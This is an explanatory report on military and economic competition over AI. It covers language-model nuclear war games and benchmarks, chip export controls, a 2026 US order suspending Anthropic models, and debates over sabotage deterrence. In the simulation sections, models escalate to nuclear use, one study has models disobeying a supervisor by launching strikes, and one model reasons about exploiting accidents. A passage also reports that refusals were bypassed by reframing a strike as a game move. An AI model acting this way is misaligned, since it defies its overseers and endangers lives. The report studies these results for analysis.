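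Such an exchange would probably not start a war by itself. According to Mueller and the MIT essay, there is strong evidence that wars do not begin by accident. Losing an uncrewed boat also kills nobody, so a government can more easily let the matter drop. But in the wars that historians have studied, people had time to decide what to do after an incident. If machines can exchange fire several more times before a leader hears of the first exchange, the leader faces a worse situation and may not know which shots the other side intended.

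### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Most experiments with language models test the models' judgement. Jensen and colleagues summarise two early ones from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run fictional nations and found that most escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which models even disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

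In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a longer, more detailed game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each came with a description but no number for its severity. Any action in the nuclear range, which began with warnings, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made it up to three steps more severe.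 Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side escalated to limited nuclear use or beyond. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it did so.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or beyond | Threat to destroy cities or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
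| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures probably overstate actual nuclear use a little. They are based on how high a model's choice ranked on the list of options, where a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited nuclear strike, so a model could be counted in the first column just for making a threat. All-out war happened three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war.

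GPT-5.2 escalated much more often in games with a deadline. Nine games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached limited nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Its win rate was zero in open-ended games and 75 per cent in those with a deadline, while Claude's fell from 100 to 33 per cent. In one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces because it had so often done less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

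The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the story are hard to separate. The rules also matter, because whoever held more territory at the deadline won, so a model that was losing on the last turn risked nothing by using nuclear weapons. A real president would still have to deal with the enemy's response afterward.

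Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models never chose any of them. The mildest step they took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, and suggests that training may have left models unable to capitulate or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is the way the game was scored. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. A side that conceded therefore tended to lose territory, and the game didn't reward a peace that suited both sides. The instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, they warned that backing down would drive away allies.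 In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, they said that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

The scoring can't explain why the models differed, since they all played by the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the dispute over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns. Claude and Gemini's game in the same scenario reached threats against cities and ended in 16 turns. With only 21 games, the exact percentages could easily change in another tournament.

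At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate move. This is much like what people worry could happen with automated systems. Some models tried to exploit these accidents. After one, for example, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it unpredictable, and that this was an opportunity.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

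Jensen and colleagues at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI asked models simpler questions many more times. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which real country made the decision and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers shuffled these options each time.

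The share of escalation responses that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses, and Claude never did. But Gemini was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent.

The nuclear share depended more on which country the model was advising than on the sentences added about the stakes. Averaged across the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The researchers don't call the differences between countries a bias, because some may be sensible. Pakistan, for example,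 threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

Models often gave different answers to the same escalation prompt. All five of a model's answers agreed 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get very different advice and not know it unless they compared answers.

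A multiple-choice test can also make models look more extreme than they are. When the only options on arms control were to cooperate or refuse, GLM and Gemini refused about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of the 24 arms control responses across all models, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. In the escalation scenarios, models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 responses.

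### From simulated crises to real ones

GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of the benchmark's escalation responses, but it reached nuclear use or a higher level of escalation in 64 per cent of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. At 2 per cent a turn, it would use them at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and 16 turns is about the average length. The rest must come from differences between the studies, such as how Payne counted threats, the pressure from an opponent, and the stories and scoring. Neither number measures a fixed readiness to use nuclear weapons that would carry over into a real crisis.

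Wording can determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Only one side in the game had nuclear weapons, and using them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The game result shows that a refusal gives little protection, since a user can get round it by rephrasing the question, although the models may have treated the strike as only a move in a game.

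Comparing models with people would help show which results are unique to models, but Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a simulated dispute over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This is a useful check on diplomatic and conventional moves, but it can't show how often a model should choose nuclear weapons, because no government has used them in a crisis between great powers.

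Simulations are better at finding faults than at estimating risk. Payne's deadline games show that a model that looks restrained in one test can behave quite differently in another. A defence ministry should want to know about such differences before buying a model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, so a model that passes every test may still fail in a crisis.

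The models in Payne's game also acted as commanders, and their choices took effect at once. In most governments they would be advisers, and a president could ignore them. Advice can still change a decision. Jensen and colleagues worry, for instance, that it could make a nuclear threat look like one of several normal options. Researchers could measure the effect of AI advice by giving officials the same crisis with and without it and comparing their decisions. Jensen and colleagues leave to future work the question of how people and models decide together.

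## How does economic competition affect military power in AI?

The language models in those simulated crises run on chips that only a few companies can make, and armed forces buy from the same companies as everyone else. A government with authority over one of those companies can limit, or threaten to limit, how a rival's forces use AI. The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips since 2022, and China can restrict the metals that go into them. Using this power tends to weaken it, because the target and anyone watching start looking for other suppliers. American controls have probably left Chinese developers short of compute, but Chinese models are not far behind American ones.

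### Power as the threat to withdraw

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a dominant country, or hegemon, that supplies something other countries need. The hegemon demands a payment, a trade restriction or a political concession, and threatens to end the supply if the target refuses. A target that refuses has to manage with substitutes, so it will comply only if meeting the demand would hurt it less than losing the supply. That loss is the most the hegemon can extract, and the economists use it to measure geoeconomic power.

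Suppose imported chips are worth 100 a year to a country, and the best substitute would be worth 70. The hegemon that supplies the chips can extract concessions that cost the country up to 30. If a substitute worth 90 becomes available, the limit falls to 10, even if the country keeps buying the hegemon's chips. The hegemon can raise the limit again by improving its own product or by making the substitute worse. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), by the same economists, gives the example of American pressure on European governments to stop using 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A telecoms technology is worth more when more countries adopt it, so each refusal also made Huawei less attractive to countries that the United States couldn't pressure directly.

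The chip controls don't quite fit this picture of a bargain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes their aim as slowing China's progress, so Washington gains from the cut-off itself rather than from a concession China might make to end it. But the same measure of power applies, because a cut-off slows a rival only to the extent that the rival's substitutes are worse.

### Why the last few per cent matter most

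A supplier's power rises slowly with its market share at first and then very steeply. In the model, when a hegemon withdraws its share ω of a country's imports of some input, the effective price of those imports is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier's version with another's. The economists set σ at 6 for goods and most services. The table also shows a value of 2, for an input that is much harder to replace.

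| Hegemon's share of imports | Price multiplied by (σ = 6) | Price multiplied by (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 2.5 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 20 |

With σ at 6, losing a supplier of 60 per cent of an input raises its effective price by 20 per cent, and losing a supplier of 95 per cent raises it by 82 per cent. Going from 25 to 60 per cent adds 14 percentage points to the price rise, while the equal step from 60 to 95 adds 62, because the buyer is left with only 5 per cent of the usual imports to build on instead of 40.

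Even a small alternative therefore makes the target much less vulnerable. If other suppliers grow from 5 to 15 per cent of its imports, the price rise it could face falls from 82 to 46 per cent. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect.

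The formula overstates the harm to a country that makes much of the input at home, which the full model adjusts for. It also assumes that firms have time to reorganise around the loss. A factory that needs a particular chip next week may have no substitute at any price, so the damage in the first months of a cut-off could be far greater.

### How self-protection fragments trade

A government that fears coercion can subsidise a domestic alternative or restrict the use of the hegemon's product. This can make sense for each country individually but leave all of them poorer. Clayton and colleagues use payment systems as their main example. Banks want to be on the system that other banks use, so the largest system is the most useful. When one government moves its banks to a national system, its own economy becomes safer, but the shared system becomes slightly less useful to everyone who stays.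 The departing government doesn't count that loss, and the remaining countries now have a stronger reason to leave too.

In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely, and all are worse off than they would be without a hegemon to fear. The hegemon also loses, because no country depends on it any more. It can therefore gain by committing to rules that limit its demands, if other countries believe it will follow them.

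The extreme result depends on strong assumptions, including that all foreign countries are alike. In the economists' more general model, a hegemon may leave countries better or worse off, because it also helps hold a shared system together. Because power rises steeply near full control, governments could also get most of the safety they want from modest diversification. Clayton and colleagues expect these pressures to grow in AI, which has large economies of scale. A developer pays to train a model once, however many countries use it, so building ten national models would mean paying most of that cost ten times.

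### Who controls AI's supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the shares of the main suppliers at each step of AI production, mostly from market data for 2024 and 2025.

| Step | Main supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms | 74% |
| AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | 86% |
| Making the most advanced chips | Taiwan | 92% |
| Packaging chips with their memory | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
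| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 100% |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% |
| Gallium production | China | 99% |

The figure for Taiwan's share of manufacturing comes from a 2021 study, and the share may have changed since. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) quotes the German economist Clemens Fuest as saying that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15 per cent and Europe less than 5 per cent.

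Akimitsu compares the steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Hirschman devised in the 1940s to study countries' dependence on their trading partners. The index adds the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so four equal suppliers score 2,500 and a single supplier scores 10,000. The use of advanced AI models scores about 1,150, while packaging scores 8,100 and gallium 9,804. Most public debate about the power of AI companies concerns the models, where customers have the most choice.

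The United States doesn't own most of the bottlenecks it uses against China. It leads in chip design, but Taiwan makes the chips, South Korean firms supply much of the memory and a Dutch firm supplies the machines that print the circuits. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that export controls on advanced AI can't work unless such partners actively participate. Clayton and colleagues reflect this by measuring American power both for the United States alone and for a coalition that includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the euro area. The coalition has much more power over every country they show than the United States has alone.

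China controls a different set of bottlenecks and has already used one of them. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, both used in electronics. The following year it banned their sale to the United States, and the price of gallium outside China rose sharply. Losing access to gallium is a bigger problem for a chip factory than paying more for it, because the factory can't make chips that contain gallium without a supply. Gallium is only a tiny part of a chip's cost. If it made up a thousandth of the cost, a tenfold price rise would make the chip less than 1 per cent more expensive.

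This kind of power may not last. Gallium is a by-product of processing aluminium ore, and Akimitsu argues that China's position comes from the refineries it built, not from its geology. Other countries could build refineries too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the harm a ban does until they are built depends on stocks and construction times, which market shares don't measure. For example, a chipmaker with a one-year stock would face a one-year shortage if a new refinery were two years away.

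Broad trade statistics can miss such dependencies. Clayton and colleagues estimate that China has little power over the United States, but their estimates group all goods together, and they acknowledge that this could hide Chinese control of rare earths and other minerals important for chips.

### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it added more restrictions a year later. The rules use performance thresholds to define which chips they cover. They work only if officials can find out who is using a chip after its sale, catch resale through third countries, and stop Chinese firms from renting the same computing power through the cloud. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the controls provide no way to do any of this.

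In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world with a new rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced caps on the computing power they could import. The rule also covered the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models for the first time. Allies in the middle tier objected. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and didn't replace it.

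Washington then loosened the controls on China in late 2025, approving limited sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the change reduces the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. By that measure, a developer limited to uncontrolled chips would now need four of them to match one controlled chip, instead of 24.

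Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission in April that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. To steer demand towards domestic manufacturers, Beijing had discouraged its developers from buying the H200, even though it outperforms the Chinese chips available to them. Meanwhile, some developers were getting smuggled American chips. By spring 2026, Beijing's policy therefore limited China's legal imports of these chips at least as much as Washington's did.

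### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Nobody can observe how good Chinese AI would have been without the export controls, so all the evidence is indirect. The best evidence that they worked is the difference in compute. Anthropic argues that the democracies' large lead in compute is partly due to the controls. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese developers, but Fuest's figures also show a fivefold American lead. It is unclear how much of that lead comes from the controls, since American companies have also spent enormous sums on data centres. The smuggling at least suggests that the controls left Chinese buyers with fewer good chips than they wanted.

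Chinese models, however, appear to be catching up with American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14. Chinese organisations also released 79 of the 164 advanced models in Akimitsu's count for 2025, compared with 68 from American ones. But a count of releases measures activity more than quality, and the shrinking gap doesn't show that the controls had no effect, since it might have shrunk faster without them.

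For military purposes, the overall gap may also matter less than the gap in particular skills. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested it on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into and cross. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest American models. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in a web browser's engine, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so about 20 times.

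The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. But a government's own hackers might well get a version without them, which makes the comparison reasonable for judging military power. It suggests that the American lead in cyber attack was still substantial in mid-2026, even if Chinese models had nearly caught up on general measures.

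Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the controls may have backfired, because denying China good chips forced it to build a cheaper, more self-sufficient industry and then give the results away. Clayton and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the controls pushed China to build up its own industry. They used language models to read earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by increasing their research and development. Lohn adds that the Chinese Communist Party may fear relying on foreign technology that an adversary could cut off in a crisis.

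More research doesn't guarantee better chips, though. More than three years after the first controls, the H200 was still better than what Chinese manufacturers could offer, and it wasn't Nvidia's best chip. China had also invested in its own chip industry for other reasons, so the controls don't explain all of that investment. The substitution argument is more convincing for models, where developers could make up for scarce compute with more efficient methods. The controls seem to have limited China's supply of compute much more than the quality of its models, and they have probably strengthened its determination to stop relying on American chips.

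None of these measures shows how China's armed forces were affected. A government can give its military priority for scarce chips, so a shortage would probably affect Alibaba's customers before it affected the army. Controls could therefore slow the Chinese economy, including the industry that its armed forces draw on, with little effect on the weapons China fields in the next few years.

### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

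On 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models without a licence. One, Fable 5, had just gone on public sale. The other, Mythos 5, is especially good at finding flaws in software and was available only to selected organisations. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

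Officials and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the US government's order to suspend access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says a trusted partner of both sides showed how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Tech Policy Press reports that officials also suspected that Chinese users could reach advanced American models and use them to attack infrastructure. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, so some saw the order as punishment.

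The legal basis was also uncertain. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter without the usual public consultation. But someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights, and Rozenshtein points out that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use.

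The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with stronger safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says Anthropic was then working with the government to extend Mythos to international partners.

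The episode showed allies, on a small scale, how a cut-off would affect their defence. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, and lost it within days. Britain asked for an exemption, and Washington refused. Meanwhile, Chatham House notes, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping America's National Security Agency to use Mythos against adversaries. A model that finds flaws in software is useful for both attack and defence, so an ally without it has to protect its networks with weaker tools than its enemies may soon have.

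French President Emmanuel Macron said his country would not buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was not a deliberate move against Europe, and nothing in the public record suggests that Washington wanted a concession from its allies. That may not reassure those allies much. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the case with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

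The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model a day after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as the market's response, but such a model takes longer than a day to train, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising. What allies buy and build over several years will show whether they really reduce their dependence.

In Clayton and colleagues' terms, Washington lost trust without asking for anything in return. A clear rule about when it would cut off access and whom it would exempt might limit the damage. Leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could do this for its members, although Chatham House expects it to increase the fears of countries left out.

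### Open-weight models as a limit on leverage

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken the threat to withdraw access. A government that has copied a model onto its own computers can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. In the earlier example, such a model raises the value of the substitute from 70 towards 100, and the hegemon's power shrinks by the same amount. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. They reduce America's leverage but give China little, because a company can't take back a model it has given away.

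Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of use on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 66 per cent in July 2026, when American developers had 33 per cent. Those shares don't hold everywhere, because OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around between models. The tests of Kimi K3 also show that for cyber operations an open-weight model was still a poor replacement for the best American ones. If the shares did hold everywhere and one model could replace another as easily as most goods, losing every American model would raise the effective price of AI by only about 8 per cent.

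The same openness helps attackers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, and anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. Export controls can do little about weights that are already on thousands of computers. The United States had the same problem with encryption in the 1990s. It classed strong encryption as a munition, but people kept publishing and copying the software, and by 2000 it had largely given up the controls.

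A downloaded model also becomes outdated. A country that relies on Chinese releases has a fallback if the US suddenly cuts off access, but it still needs Chinese companies to keep publishing new versions. China has export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that it could restrict later models, for example if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. The country relying on these models also needs hardware to run them. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 trillion bytes, more than any single AI chip can hold in its memory, so running the model requires a group of advanced chips working together. Most countries would have to buy those chips from Nvidia, which still needs US government permission to sell its best chips to some countries.

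## How do racing, escalation and economic competition affect one another?

Racing, escalation and economic competition interact, meaning that a change in one can change the others. For example, when the US government decides who may buy advanced chips, it also changes who leads the AI race and how threatened the country that is behind feels. Racing gives states a reason to attack early, though nuclear weapons make open war over AI unlikely. Trade can restrain war or provoke it, depending on whether states expect the trade to last. War speeds up military AI and redirects industry. A single policy can therefore lower the risk of war in one way and raise it in another.

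| Interaction | How it works | Usual direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing on escalation | A state that expects to fall behind attacks while it can | Raises the risk of war | Past preventive wars and models, but no case over AI |
| Racing on economic competition | Governments restrict exports and subsidise chipmakers to stay ahead | Intensifies it | Strong: American and Chinese policy since 2022 |
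| Economic competition on racing | Lost supplies slow a rival but push it to make its own | Mixed | Fair, though indirect |
| Economic competition on escalation | Trade gives states something to lose, unless they expect to lose it anyway | Depends on expectations | Statistical studies that disagree, and historical cases |
| Escalation on racing | Wars test weapons and show others what works | Usually speeds it up | Strong for drones, none for AGI |
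| Escalation on economic competition | Wars use up munitions, bring sanctions and move factories to military work | Intensifies it | Strong |

The chip controls already illustrate the two effects between racing and economic competition. The other four involve war, and they are harder to judge.

### Why a race could lead to a preventive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have launched such attacks before, as Rendall and colleagues note. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival will gain overwhelming power from AI and use it against them, at a loss of L. An attack would cost c and would stop the rival with probability q. Attacking then makes sense if

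q × p × L > c

If L is 100, c is 20 and the attack is certain to work, the government attacks when p is above 20 per cent. If the attack has only a 50 per cent chance of working, p has to be above 40 per cent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the same comparison but assumes that an attack always works.

The formula also shows how a threatened state can avert an attack. The state can hide and protect its data centres, which lowers q, threaten to retaliate, which raises c, or reassure its rival, which lowers p. Karl Mueller discusses all three in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Of the three, threatening to retaliate is the least useful against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

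For nuclear powers, c is enormous. If war counts as a loss of 90 on the same scale, even a perfectly effective attack makes sense only when p is above 90 per cent. This is consistent with *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study of three scenarios, which rates the absolute probability of war as low. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a government would be most willing to take such a risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

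The RAND study also finds that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI expects to lose less by attacking and to be more likely to succeed. If so, the leader in a race may be more dangerous than the laggard, although most of the discussion is about the laggard's fears.

Sabotage needs much less provocation than war. A cyberattack that costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of working makes sense once p is above 5 per cent. That cost should include the risk of retaliation, which the saboteur may underestimate.

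Simulations add little evidence here. In every crisis Payne simulated about a shift in power, the language models produced arguments for acting before the balance changed. But the scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, so these arguments partly repeated the models' instructions.

### Deterrence by threatening to disable AI projects

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments turn the temptation to attack into a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each major power would threaten to disable any rival AI project that seemed about to give its owner overwhelming power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how this sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks, to corrupting a model during its training, to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally the threat alone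 would keep states from pursuing provocative projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are easy to sabotage. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

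MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, which rests on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, however, the saboteur attacks before the harm occurs, so it doesn't need to survive a first strike. The threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the attack.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are visible but don't show how good a rival's algorithms are. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Washington could also overestimate China's progress if it saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concluded that it was close to superintelligence.

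False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose analysts assess 1,000 projects, of which 50 are dangerous, and correctly classify 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 90 per cent of the rest. They will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two in three alarms will be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would encourage states to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds this circular because a state would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but couldn't tell when to carry out the threat without them. Spying could provide the missing information, but an agency that can see how far a rival has got can also steal its methods. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not give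 any state better intelligence about its rivals, but a government needs better evidence if it has promised to attack on the basis of it.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the line that would justify an attack should be fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs its successors without human help. MIRI objects that this line is very close to the danger, and that the final stage could be too quick for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have this stage lasting months to years. A more serious objection is that AI takes over research gradually, so a rival could approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early steps are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack, by contrast,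 is a clear line.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. The example is only partly reassuring, because automated research, unlike a national blackout, is neither sudden nor obvious. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in one place. Inspectors could check compliance with that line more easily, but it would delay many harmless uses of AI.

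Even a well-timed threat may be too weak to deter a state. Suppose the state values superintelligence at 100 and its project costs 10. If sabotage would destroy the project and do nothing else, the threat deters the state only if the sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to succeed. MIRI doubts that it would be. The computer worm Stuxnet, built to wreck centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. If the saboteur would also inflict a further loss of 50, whether or not the sabotage worked, the threshold would fall to 40 per cent. But inflicting that loss means attacking things other than the AI project, which brings the two states closer to war.

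Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring the warnings. This claim is more modest than the claim that MAIM would deter rivals, and easier to defend.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by the RAND researcher Mazarr, makes the strongest case that MAIM would be unstable. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other obsessively, having committed itself to start a war on ambiguous evidence. MAIM also depends on each side being able to disarm the other, whereas the nuclear peace depended on neither having that ability.

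Much of this dispute depends on how fast AI would produce overwhelming power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. In that case, no single moment would be worth a war, but nothing would clearly trigger MAIM either. If AI produced overwhelming power within a few days, rivals would have the strongest reason to attack but almost no time to detect and disable the project. MAIM seems most useful between these cases, when a dangerous project takes many months and outsiders can recognise it.

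### When a promise of restraint can avert an attack

The leader could give its rivals less reason to attack instead of trying to deter them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. Patell and Guest use a model to explore what would make such a promise credible.

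State A is developing AI that will give it overwhelming power. A is either restrained, and would gain nothing from dominating State B, or aggressive. Only A knows which. The game then has three steps:

1. A chooses a signal with a cost of m.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game and costs each side c.
3. If B has not attacked, A obtains its overwhelming power and decides whether to use it. Using it costs B more than a war would have, and gives an aggressive A a gain of V. If A holds back, neither side loses anything apart from any cost of the signal that A cannot avoid.

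A costly signal can show that A is restrained if an aggressive state would not send it. It can also change A's choice in the last step by making domination unprofitable. Whether it does either depends on when the signal makes A worse off.

| Type of signal | When A pays | Example | Can it avert an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
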